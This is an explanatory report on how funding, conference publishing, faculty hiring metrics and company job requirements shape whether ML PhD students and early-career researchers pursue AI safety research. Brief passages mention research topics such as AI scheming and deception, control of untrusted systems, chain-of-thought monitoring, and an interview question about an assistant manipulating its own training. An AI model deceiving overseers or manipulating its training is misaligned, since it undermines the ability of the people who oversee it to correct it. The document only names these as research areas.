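# Career incentives facing machine learning PhD students and early-career academics who want to work on AI safety

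## How a machine learning doctorate works and what counts as safety research

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. A doctorate (PhD) in it is the usual training for researchers in the field, both in universities and in companies. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially more capable future ones. Some doctoral students want to do this research, but whether they do depends partly on what they need to draw a salary, finish the degree and find a job afterwards.

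### From admission to the thesis

In the United States, students apply to a department, usually in the autumn or winter before the programme starts, and a committee of professors decides whom to admit. Committees often admit a student because one professor wants to work with them. That professor becomes the student's advisor (called a supervisor in Britain), directing their research and in many cases paying for it. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of the yearly Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments, reports 47,267 applications and 5,955 offers for 2025, or about one offer for every eight applications. The ratio is rough because many people apply to several departments. In the United Kingdom, students more often apply to work with a named supervisor, sometimes on a project the supervisor has already described and secured funding for.

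American students spend much of their first two years on courses and then take a qualifying exam that admits them to full-time research. British students tend to arrive with a master's degree, take few or no courses, and have their progress reviewed after about a year. In both countries research starts early. The advisor commonly suggests the first problem, because new students can seldom tell which open questions they could answer in a year. That problem leads to the first paper, and later papers tend to build on the first.

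From their second or third year, many students spend a summer, usually about three months, as interns at a company, where they use its computers to work on a problem relevant to its business. Internships attract students partly because they offer access to the strongest models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the news site Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that many researchers feel they must be in industry to work on state-of-the-art systems. According to the article, access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

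The thesis often consists of several published papers and an introduction that connects them. The student completes the degree by defending the thesis before a panel of examiners. Across all of science and engineering, the median American graduate of 2024 took 5.6 years from entering the doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. The median was 5.7 years in both 2014 and 2019. Counting from the start of any graduate study, including an earlier master's degree, the 2024 median was 6.8 years. A full-time British doctorate usually takes three to four years, and funding commonly stops then even if the thesis isn't ready.

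### Who pays the student

A doctoral student in computing normally receives a stipend to live on and has tuition covered. The money comes in three forms.

Under a research assistantship, the advisor pays the student's stipend and tuition from a research grant, and the student works on that grant. Under a teaching assistantship, the department pays, and the student marks work and runs classes. Teaching takes time away from research but does not tie the student to a particular grant. The university or an outside body can also award the student a fellowship. If the fellowship is not tied to the advisor's grants, it is a portable fellowship, which the student can take to a different problem and sometimes to a different advisor. One example is the *Technical PhD Fellowships* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

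Many students pass through all three during a degree. In the United Kingdom the usual term is studentship. A studentship can be tied to either the student or a project, which greatly affects how freely the student can choose a topic.

None of these pays well by the standards of the industry next door. The average stipend for a computer science PhD is roughly a fifth of the median salary of technical staff at OpenAI, as Transformer reports. (OpenAI is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models; Anthropic and Google DeepMind are others.)

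### Why credit comes from conference papers

A machine learning researcher's publication record is a list of conference papers, rather than journal articles as in most sciences. Papers count far more in academic hiring if they appear at one of a few selective, peer-reviewed conferences, known as top-tier conferences. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Unlike at conferences in other fields, researchers submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, reviewers judge it, and the organisers accept about a quarter of submissions.

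The usual explanation for publishing at conferences rather than in journals is speed. A journal decision may take a year or more, by which time other groups have moved on, while a conference decision takes a few months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. Researchers therefore post preprints, which are papers put online before any review, and the best-known results have often circulated on social media well before the conference opens.

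Preprints spread results quickly, but students still earn credit mainly through conference papers. Acceptance shows that outside reviewers approved the work, so an examiner or employer from another subfield can give credit for a paper without reading it. Some safety researchers outside universities skip conference review and publish on LessWrong, an internet forum where many of their colleagues read and comment within days. A doctoral student who published only there would reach the right readers but probably have little to show a thesis committee.

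### Where graduates go

After the thesis, a graduate can take a postdoc (a research job of a few years in someone else's group), a faculty post, or a job in industry. In North America, most academics aim for a tenure-track faculty post, which becomes permanent if the holder passes a review, typically after five to seven years. Britain has no exact equivalent, though new lecturers usually serve a probation.

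Most AI doctorates lead to industry. Of the new AI PhDs of 2024 in the United States and Canada, 62.75% went into industry, 31.59% into academia and 1.96% into government, according to Taulbee Survey data in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The rest were self-employed, unemployed or in another situation. Industry's share of the graduates in the three sectors fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, because the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145 while the number entering industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. The report's list of highlights describes industry's share as flat over this period, but its own chart contradicts that.

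The move towards academia may already have reversed, though the newest figures cover all of computing and do not separate out AI. Among 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, the Computing Research Association found that the share of graduates with known jobs who went into academia fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, while the share who went into industry went back up from 54.8% to 61.4%. Across all the American departments that responded in 2025, 935 graduates went into industry and 488 into academia.

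Those departments did not know what happened to another 578 graduates, more than a quarter of the 2,093 total. Industry's share would be 72% if all of them had gone there and 45% if none had. Some institutions also do not respond to the Taulbee Survey. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts its average response rate among American institutions at 73%, compared with more than 90% for the federal Survey of Earned Doctorates, which asks the graduates themselves.

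Academia also includes many jobs besides professorships. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new doctorate recipients in computer and information sciences with a definite postdoc commitment rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Other academic commitments also grew, but some of the additional academic jobs were clearly temporary. Permanent posts cannot keep pace with the supply of graduates. The median department in the Taulbee Survey awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025. At that rate, a professor would train about thirteen new PhDs over thirty years but vacate only one post.

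### What counts as safety research

No authority decides which papers count as safety research, and definitions vary widely. The Future of Life Institute publishes a strict one because it has to decide whom to fund. Its definition concerns existential catastrophe, meaning an event such as human extinction that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. Research qualifies if it analyses the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, or identifies research that would lower the risk. Technical work qualifies if its success could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. The institute's examples include giving AI systems objectives that do not reward deceiving their overseers, and protecting advanced systems against cyberattack.

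Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, qualifies only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could behave catastrophically in the future, perhaps in circumstances unlike those of its training. Work that merely makes AI more competent does not qualify by default, and neither does work to prevent smaller harms, which the institute calls valuable but outside its scope. Either kind can still qualify as part of a coherent plan for using the results to reduce existential risk. Because the plan matters as well as the method, the same experiment could count as existential safety research for one student and not for another.

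The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. It covers research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or hostile), explainability and unwanted bias. The broad definition still leaves out some work that the strict one includes, as the last row below shows.

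| Research | Future of Life Institute | ETO |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping self-driving cars from colliding | Only within a plan against existential risk | Yes |
| Removing racial bias from predictions of reoffending | Only within a plan against existential risk | Yes |
| Explaining how a model reaches its outputs | Only where it helps to assess catastrophic behaviour | Yes |
| Making models more accurate in general | Only within a plan against existential risk | Usually no |
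| Setting out the technical problems whose solution would reduce existential risk | Yes | Usually no |

Any estimate of the field's size depends on a choice like this. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives the most carefully documented recent count, which it uses to support its argument that safety research neglects harm to Black communities. It draws on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model first sorted the papers into four classes, one of them safety, and kept doubtful cases. A second pass scored how central the class's concern was to each paper and removed papers where it was minor. This left 2,182 of the 3,172 candidates for the safety class.

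On that count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. The weakest step is judging whether safety is central to a paper. A model from a different family gave the same answer in 85% of cases, but most papers pass this test, so the two would often agree by chance, and agreement beyond chance was only moderate. The study also leaves out workshops, journals and preprints, where a lot of safety work appears.

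The definition behind the 6.4% leaves out most work on robustness and fairness, but it is looser on interpretability than the Future of Life Institute's. Silva counts any work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even on toy models. Interpretability makes up 35% of the safety papers, or 72% when combined with red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and alignment training (training a model to behave as people want). Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about scheming and deception by AI, control of untrusted systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Safety research has grown, but mostly in topics that an ordinary machine learning group could take up without any concern about catastrophe.

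Other counts show the same trend but different levels. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, also used a language model on titles and abstracts, but only from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It puts safety at 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, not yet including NeurIPS 2026. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the share at only about 2%, despite its broader definition. That figure covers 2018 to 2023, before the steepest growth, and is a share of all AI research with an English title and abstract, most of which does not appear at top-tier conferences.

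According to the forum post, five of nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. By the post's estimate, its search missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to explain the fall in the share of linked papers. Most people who now publish on safety at these conferences appear to work outside dedicated safety organisations. Safety has also become more accepted among academics. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment, the effort to make AI act in line with human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic".

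A student who would choose a safety problem if it were no worse for their career still has to pick one problem for the next paper. The advisor has to deliver on a grant. Conference reviewers want a clear result and may not care what it is for. A company offering an internship has its own research questions, and a safety funder may ask how the work bears on human extinction. Sometimes one problem satisfies them all. When none does, the student has to decide whose priorities to follow, usually with several years of the degree left and no job lined up.

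## What universities count when they hire machine learning faculty

PhD students who want to become professors have to guess how hiring committees will judge their work several years later. Departments seldom explain why they chose one candidate over another, so the evidence about what they value comes mainly from job advertisements, candidates' publication records and the advice professors write for each other. Most of this evidence covers computer science as a whole, and very little is about AI safety.

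### The advertised post

When a university allows a department to fill a post, the department can ask for a particular field or invite applicants from all of computer science. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) covers advertisements from 423 institutions, nearly all of them American, for tenured and tenure-track posts starting in 2024. About three quarters of the institutions named preferred topics. Where they did, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data mining together made up 21% of the posts, up from 18% a year earlier and the highest share in the ten years of the study. Security came second at 18%.

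Wills's list of more than a hundred topics from the advertisements includes "Responsible AI" and the ethics, fairness and explainability of AI, but not AI safety. He collected them in late 2023, and departments may have changed their wording since. For 2026/27, Boston University's *Faculty Positions* lists an endowed chair in AI and assistant professorships in human-centred AI and in AI for science and engineering. The University of Georgia's *Hiring tenure track assistant professor positions* offers one post in AI security and another in system security. AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings*, a board for academic posts, has a "Security and Trustworthy AI" category with one post. The closest labels to safety in these listings belong to neighbouring fields, but the listings are too few to show how often departments advertise for safety.

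Safety researchers can still get posts that do not mention safety. A machine learning post is open to someone who applies machine learning to safety problems, and a quarter of the institutions in Wills's study named no topic. Transformer reports that Boston University has recruited the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra. But a safety candidate for a general post competes with researchers from across machine learning and has to do well on the measures the whole field uses.

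There may also be fewer posts to compete for. *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education*, an article on the job board Academic Jobs, reports 588 tenure-track posts in computer science for 2026, 33% fewer than in 2024, with 29% of them in AI. The article does not name its source, but the drop is consistent with Wills's estimate of 879 posts for 2024. If both sets of figures are right, the number of AI posts fell from about 185 to about 171 even as their share rose.

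In *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022*, a survey by the Computing Research Association (CRA), 148 institutions reported hiring 289 of the 379 faculty they sought, or 76%.

### From the first screening to the vote

A well-known department may receive several hundred applications for a post. Each usually contains a CV, research and teaching statements, a few papers and the names of at least three referees. A small committee of professors has to narrow these to a list short enough to read properly, and publication counts matter most at this stage. A professor who works on databases cannot quickly judge a paper on interpretability, but can count the candidate's papers at top-tier conferences and see how many are first-author. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work. The committee can also quickly see where the candidate studied and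 with whom.

The committee then reads the recommendation letters. A good letter explains what the candidate contributed and compares them with others at the same stage, so a referee can argue that one paper matters more than another candidate's six. Referees can also vouch for work that never went to a conference. Letters help only if the committee trusts the referees, and a student whose readers mostly work outside universities may struggle to find three professors who know the work well.

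Departments typically interview a handful of candidates. Each gives a talk to the whole department and spends a day or two meeting professors, who want to know whether the candidate has a research plan, can teach and can attract grants. A candidate in safety also has to persuade people from other fields that the problem is real and that progress is possible. The number of papers matters less at this stage because everyone on the shortlist has enough. The professors then vote, and a dean normally approves the offer. Supporters may bring up paper counts again at this point if they need to defend their choice to colleagues who do not know the field.

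The Computing Research Association (CRA) has tried to get hiring committees to rely less on publication counts. *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (Friedman and Schneider, 2015), a memo that the CRA's board adopted, argues that success in research should not be mainly a matter of numbers. For hiring, it recommends judging candidates on their top one or two publications, together with the research statement and other standard material, according to Informatics Europe's *CRA recommendations for hiring, promotion and tenure*. The committee behind the memo interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industrial computing units, the Computing Community Consortium reports. This advice suggests that departments were not already hiring this way. It is unclear how far they have followed it since, but *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) still describes publication records at prestigious venues as a common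 criterion for hiring and tenure.

### What predicted where new professors went

The most detailed study of computer science hiring, *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016), tested for gender bias using the careers of 2,659 professors at 205 departments in the United States and Canada. All had earned their doctorate and taken their first assistant professorship within this group of departments, starting that job between 1970 and 2011.

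The researchers measured a department's prestige by where its graduates found jobs. They ranked the departments so that as few people as possible had become professors at a higher-ranked department than the one they graduated from. Even in the best rankings, 12% had moved up.

Productivity was harder to measure, because a typical publication record in one subfield would be exceptional in another. The researchers counted each person's publications up to one year after the start of their first assistant professorship. An algorithm then used the words in the publications' titles to estimate how much of each person's work fell into each of ten subfields. For each subfield, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations the person's count was above or below the average. They then averaged these scores, weighted by the share of the person's work in each subfield. For example, someone who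 did three quarters of their work in machine learning and a quarter in theory would score 0.75 if they were one standard deviation above average in machine learning and average in theory.

They then simulated the job market year by year. The more prestigious departments tended to choose first, and each chose among the remaining candidates with probabilities that depended on the candidates' characteristics. The researchers measured the error as the gap in rank between the department where the simulation placed a person and the one that actually hired them. They added characteristics one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the error most.

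The difference in prestige between the doctoral and hiring departments was the strongest predictor of where people were hired, followed by productivity and then the prestige of the hiring department. The most prestigious departments were also the most selective. Postdoctoral training and staying in the same region were the weakest predictors. Neither made a significant difference alone, though together they made a small one. Former postdocs had published more, so a postdoc seems to have helped mainly by giving people time to write papers. Gender did not significantly improve the predictions, but its estimated effect amounted to a woman needing about one more paper, or roughly 10% more, than an otherwise equivalent man to get an equally good post.

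Students have little control over prestige after admission, so publications are the part of their record they can still change. But the study cannot show how many they need. Everyone in the data got a job, so the results explain where people went rather than whether they were hired. The model also assumes that departments fill nearly all their openings, which was not true in the 2022 survey. The paper count weights workshop and top-tier conference papers equally, and the data end just before the deep learning boom.

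Candidates now also take longer to reach a faculty post. In the same data, 15.5% of those who started before 2002 had been postdocs, compared with 28.1% of those who started afterwards. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), which covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, found that the gap between doctorate and faculty post had lengthened over the past two decades. A student who applies straight from a doctorate may therefore be competing with people who have had several more years to publish.

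### How many papers candidates have now

Luo looked at 57 doctoral students and postdocs who gave job talks at one top-30 computer science department in 2024–25. To compare them across fields, he measured their papers in "ICLR points", where one point is the average effort behind one paper at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. The median AI candidate had about 5 points from first-author papers and 11.7 from all papers. The data don't show which candidates were hired.

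Luo calculates the points by dividing the number of professors in an area by the number of papers at its top-tier conferences from 2019 to 2023. A professor who publishes in several areas counts as a fraction of a person in each. These are some of the results:

| Area | Professors | Papers | ICLR points per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1,046 | 16,751 | 0.83 |
| Machine learning | 1,717 | 22,851 | 1.00 |
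| Natural language processing | 767 | 9,420 | 1.08 |
| Algorithms and complexity | 483 | 2,121 | 3.03 |
| Computer security | 656 | 2,769 | 3.15 |
| Programming languages | 278 | 736 | 5.03 |

On these figures, one programming languages paper takes as much effort as five in machine learning. The method assumes that professors in every area work equally hard and put most of their effort into these conferences. It also counts conference papers that companies write without any professor, which probably makes machine learning papers seem to take less effort than they do. Luo warns that grants, student numbers and each conference's standards affect the results, and that committees should not use the points as their only criterion.

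Even so, the differences help explain why two professors can disagree about the same CV. Three machine learning papers may seem like a weak record to a machine learning professor and a good one to a professor in programming languages. A student who studies attacks on AI systems could publish at either a machine learning or a security conference. On Luo's measure, the security paper would represent about three times as much effort, but a committee that only counted papers would treat the two as equal.

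### How CSRankings counts

Luo takes his list of conferences from CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments. According to its *FAQ*, CSRankings relies only on publications, while the older *U.S. News* ranking surveys department heads and directors of graduate studies. To count, a paper must be at least six pages long and appear at a listed conference. CSRankings divides the credit equally among coauthors, so a professor who writes a paper with four others gets a fifth of a point.

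CSRankings adds up a department's points for papers in each area, adds one to each total, and takes the geometric mean across areas. With two areas, a department with 10 points in each scores √(11 × 11) = 11, while a department with 50 points in one and none in the other scores √(51 × 1) = 7.1. Large departments that already publish a lot in machine learning therefore gain little from another paper there and would gain more from one in an area where they are weak, so the ranking encourages machine learning papers less than its reputation might suggest.

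It affects safety research mainly through its choice of venues. A safety paper at NeurIPS earns the same credit as any other NeurIPS paper, but none of the 64 conferences on Luo's list is devoted to AI safety or AI ethics. Professors also get little credit for large collaborations, such as 0.04 of a point for a paper with 25 authors.

CSRankings ranks departments, mainly for prospective graduate students. It can affect hiring because a paper that someone wrote as a student can earn credit for the department that later hires them as a professor. The blog post *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) argues that people rationally shape their careers and publications around rankings. According to CSRankings, professors already aim for the venues it counts, so the ranking rewards what they would do anyway. Some departments refer to it in their guidance. For example, Washington State University's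 *CS Publication Venues* marks the conferences that CSRankings counts with an asterisk.

### Several short projects or one long one

A hypothetical student has five years and can complete five one-year projects, spend the whole time on one safety project, or do two one-year projects followed by a three-year safety project. Each project produces one paper, and each submission to a conference has a 25% chance of acceptance, close to the usual rate. The student can submit each paper once or up to three times. With up to three attempts, a paper's chance of acceptance is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

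| Plan | Expected papers, one attempt | Chance of none, one attempt | Expected papers, three attempts | Chance of none, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five short projects | 1.25 | 24% | 2.9 | 1.3% |
| Two short, one three-year | 0.75 | 42% | 1.7 | 7.5% |
| One five-year project | 0.25 | 75% | 0.6 | 42% |

Even if the five-year project produces a much stronger paper, with a 50% chance of acceptance at each of three attempts, the student still has a 12.5% chance of finishing with no accepted paper. That is more than nine times the risk with five short projects. To match their risk, the long paper would need a 76% chance of acceptance at each attempt, and the student would still have at most one paper.

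The calculation leaves out the months that resubmission takes. It also treats each decision as independent, but a student who writes badly or has a poor advisor may fail repeatedly, which makes the short projects riskier than they look here. Long projects can also produce papers along the way. A committee that followed Friedman and Schneider's advice might prefer one outstanding paper to three ordinary ones.

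But the student has to choose years before knowing who will sit on the committee. On these assumptions, publishing five first-author papers, as Luo's median AI candidate had, would take almost nine projects, or one every seven months. Successful candidates presumably have acceptance odds better than 25%, and some have had extra years as postdocs. Su and Su warn in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that noisy review scores can also encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of a lucky result.

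A one-year safety project has the same chance of publication as any other one-year project, provided reviewers are equally interested. Students are at a disadvantage when their safety problem needs several years of work before there is anything to publish, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to measure progress on it.

### Safety work that earns little credit

Some safety research never becomes a conference paper. Researchers post arguments and early results on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Others write technical reports on their tests of a company's model, or research agendas that only colleagues see. A candidate can list this work on a CV and describe it in a research statement, but a committee that counts top-tier papers will count none of it, though companies may give it more weight.

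In *Publish or perish*, David Krueger (2023) argues that researchers outside universities should publish more of their work formally. In what he calls a stylised account of a few conversations, people gave three reasons for not submitting to machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger concludes that the problem is incentives, and that funders should perhaps pay only for work that outsiders can readily understand. He also suggests, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from competition, but says he is not accusing anyone of bad motives.

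Several commenters disagreed with the post. One, who approaches alignment from neuroscience, thought that writing for conferences would cut some people's safety research by half or more, especially if it changed which problems they chose. Another pointed out that anyone can read a forum post, whereas many journals charge for access. A researcher who writes for both audiences defended peer review, saying that it forced him to think more clearly and that reviewers would quickly reject some forum work for repeating results its authors did not know about.

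AI safety researchers and mainstream machine learning researchers seem to repeat each other's work. The forum post *You should go to ML conferences* reports a "vague impression" that mainstream machine learning rediscovers conceptual ideas one to five years after safety researchers discuss them. Language processing researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods, according to Transformer. Faculty search committees are likely to credit whoever published the idea at a conference.

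The argument that conferences take too much time is strongest for people who already have a salary from a safety organisation. A student who skips them will lack conference papers, the part of an academic record that a hiring committee can check most easily. One commenter told a researcher who already had a PhD that others early in their careers would struggle to be taken seriously without a record that was easier to assess.

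Venues may matter less now that the best-known results circulate before the conference. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that researchers have less reason to publish at NeurIPS or ICML if their influence depends mostly on "how many Twitter likes you get". This is a plausible account of how ideas spread, and it may partly hold for hiring, since a professor who admired a preprint can say so in a letter. But neither Luo nor Way and colleagues measured how widely people read a candidate's work, so their results cannot show whether a famous preprint, which most students don't have, makes up for a missing conference paper.

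### The years before tenure

New professors still face pressure to publish, because the tenure review typically follows within five to seven years. Departments look at research, teaching and service, and ask senior researchers elsewhere to assess the candidate's work. Departments usually want evidence that the professor can run a research group, which means winning grants and publishing with students. Few require a set number of papers, so new professors tend to judge what is enough by looking at colleagues who recently got tenure.

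The CRA's 2015 memo asked for changes to hiring, tenure and promotion. The CRA's *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025) followed a working group's study of difficulties in all three. It advises committees and department chairs on preparing a promotion case, and the CRA suggests that junior researchers can also use it to explain their contributions. A professor with an unusual record, such as a few long safety projects and some influential reports, would need such an explanation more than most.

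Unlike a student, a professor can spread risk across several people's projects. In a group of four students, one can work on a long safety problem while the other three produce papers at the usual rate. But new professors have few students at first. A student who arrives in the professor's second year and takes the median 5.6 years will graduate at about the time of the tenure decision, and the outside assessors write their letters months before that decision. If the student spends the whole doctorate on one problem, the paper will probably come too late to help the professor's case.

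## What safety teams at AI companies look for when they hire

Most new AI PhDs in North America go into industry, so a student who wants to work on safety may well apply to a company rather than a university. The safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind list their requirements in job advertisements, and some people who hire for safety organisations have described their preferences in interviews. Companies publish very little about whom they hire.

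### Degrees, papers and engineering

Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) advertises a job running experiments on the risks from powerful future AI systems. The company wants significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, some experience of empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety work. Experience of writing research papers is a plus. Candidates need no formal credentials, though the advertisement also gives a minimum of a bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training and experience. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* from April 2024 has the same line about papers, so the company has kept this policy for at least two years.

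Other teams at Anthropic ask for more education. The company wants a master's degree, a PhD or equivalent experience for its *Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* role, which involves training models to be honest and to reason well about moral questions. It also lists an advanced degree among the qualifications for its pre-training team, which builds the underlying models.

OpenAI's requirements vary more. It asks for a PhD or equivalent research experience for its *Researcher, Alignment* role. For *Researcher, Alignment Science*, it names no degree and gives competitive programming and mathematics contests as examples of a strong record in technical problem-solving. It also names no degree for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job studying whether people can oversee a model by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

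Two of OpenAI's jobs call for several years of experience, which a new graduate might not have. For *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, the company wants a PhD or other degree, at least two years in AI safety and at least four in research engineering. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, a senior post, it wants at least four years in red-teaming, security research or a related field, and a strong research record, which applicants can show through publications, open-source projects or influential work inside a company. OpenAI does not say whether years spent on a doctorate count as experience. By contrast, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is open to people with no background in safety, including those who have only recently decided that it matters.

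Google DeepMind's requirements depend on the team. Its AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on severe risks from future systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. The job advertisement *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and some experience working with research teams. Google DeepMind's US advertisement for the job, posted three weeks later, has the same minimum requirements.

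The Gemini Safety team, which is responsible for how the company's current Gemini models behave, gives more weight to academic work. For the role of *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, Google DeepMind wants a PhD or equivalent practical experience and treats a record of publications at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML as an advantage. Candidates for *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) must have at least one paper at a machine learning conference or in a journal. For *Research Scientist, Evaluations, Security and Privacy, DeepMind*, a submission is enough. Submissions to public repositories count, so a preprint that no conference has accepted would apparently qualify.

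Some of the variation in these requirements comes from seniority and from the difference between scientists and engineers, rather than from what each team thinks of academic work. The post that requires a published paper also requires six years of experience in machine learning and language modelling, and its holder would build and lead a team. In *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind asks for five years of software development and prefers, but does not require, a master's degree or PhD.

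| Job | Degree | Publications | Practical experience | Date of copy or posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | Bachelor's or equivalent | A plus | Significant software, machine learning or research engineering | 30 June 2026 |
| Anthropic, alignment finetuning | Master's, PhD or equivalent | A plus | Strong programming; training models | 9 January 2026 |
| OpenAI, alignment | PhD or equivalent | Not mentioned | Strong engineering, especially of large systems | Undated |
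| OpenAI, alignment science | Not mentioned | Not asked for, but part of the job | Excellent engineering; training or testing large models | 9 June 2026 |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | Helpful, not required | One way to show a research record | Four years in red-teaming, security or similar | 9 June 2026 |
| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigations | PhD or other degree | Not mentioned | Four years of research engineering, two in safety | 10 August 2026 |
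| OpenAI, chain-of-thought monitoring | Not mentioned | Not asked for, but part of the job | Training, testing or debugging large models | 10 August 2026 |
| OpenAI, agent safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Proven strength in engineering or model research | 3 September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety engineer | Bachelor's or equivalent | Not mentioned | Three years in software or machine learning | 23 July 2026 |
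| Google DeepMind, Gemini safety scientist | PhD or equivalent | An advantage | Significant post-training of language models | 18 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, senior Gemini safety scientist | PhD or equivalent | At least one | Six years in machine learning and language modelling | 5 June 2026 |

Only one of these eleven advertisements requires applicants to have a paper, and a single paper is enough. Four others list papers as an advantage or as one way to show research ability, and the remaining six do not list them among the qualifications. Where the companies ask for a PhD, they accept something else in its place, but they always want practical experience with software or models.

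The median AI candidate in Luo's sample of faculty job talks had the equivalent of about five first-author papers at top-tier conferences. That is more than the companies' advertisements require, but those requirements are for applying, and Luo's candidates had already reached an interview.

### How Google DeepMind interviews

In a 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team names three qualities it especially wants: mission alignment, agency and teamwork. The team defines mission alignment as agreeing that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and that the team has a responsibility to do something about it. People with agency start work without waiting for instructions and can make decisions under uncertainty. The team looks for people who already think the problem is real, whereas a safety candidate at a university may have to persuade sceptical professors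 of this.

The team encourages applicants to add a note to their CV, with one paragraph on why they would fit and one on why they want to join. It asks them to be blunt and warns that commitment to the mission can be hard to judge from a CV alone. After reading the CVs and notes, the team holds a short screening interview, designed so that long practice helps little. A fairly small number of candidates go on to about four remote interviews, and a very small number then meet particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

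The team lets candidates use coding agents, AI tools that write and run code with little supervision, in every engineering interview. It expects most people who choose not to use them to fail, because it cares mainly about how productive someone would be with them. Researchers still have to be fairly skilled engineers, but some jobs focus more on engineering and do not require an experienced researcher.

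In its 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind said that people often overestimate what its safety team requires. Engineers did not need a PhD, and research scientists could show comparable research skill instead. Applicants also did not need to have read hundreds of papers and blog posts about alignment. An interviewer might ask whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would try to manipulate that training. The question is too vague to have a correct answer, and the interviewer wants to see how the candidate approaches it.

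### Why a trusted reference can outweigh a paper

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, safety organisations, think tanks, funding bodies and government. Most worked on technical safety. MATS concludes that employers learn far more about a candidate from having worked with them directly, or from a strong endorsement by a colleague they trust, than from credentials, interviews or even publications.

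MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, and an organisation that grows too quickly overloads them even if it has plenty of money. Employers therefore prefer people who can choose a problem and work on it with little guidance. A new hire who needs close supervision takes up time that a senior researcher could have spent on someone else. The person who supervised a published paper knows how much help its first author needed, which readers cannot tell from the paper.

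A reference is only useful if the referee distinguishes between candidates. MATS quotes a complaint about academic letters that "every professor says their students are brilliant". In an invented example, 100 people apply and ten of them can work independently. If every professor recommends every student, a recommended applicant still has a 10% chance of being one of the ten. If safety researchers instead recommend eight of the ten and nine of the other ninety, 47% of the people they recommend (eight of 17) can work independently.

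Safety teams and faculty committees both rely on references, but they trust different people. A reference from a well-known machine learning professor can help a candidate greatly in a faculty search but much less with a safety team that has never worked with that professor. Some organisations therefore wanted fellowship mentors to write standard evaluations of a fellow's research judgement, speed, communication and independence. Others doubted that a three-month fellowship project was long enough to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let an organisation screen four or five times as many people.

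Some larger organisations could have grown but had internal limits on staff numbers, so supervision does not explain every refusal to hire. Anthropic's finetuning team, for instance, had filled its posts for 2025 and was only collecting expressions of interest for later. The companies also rely heavily on their existing engineers to put safety methods into products, because those engineers already know the internal code. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they have expertise in an area such as testing language models.

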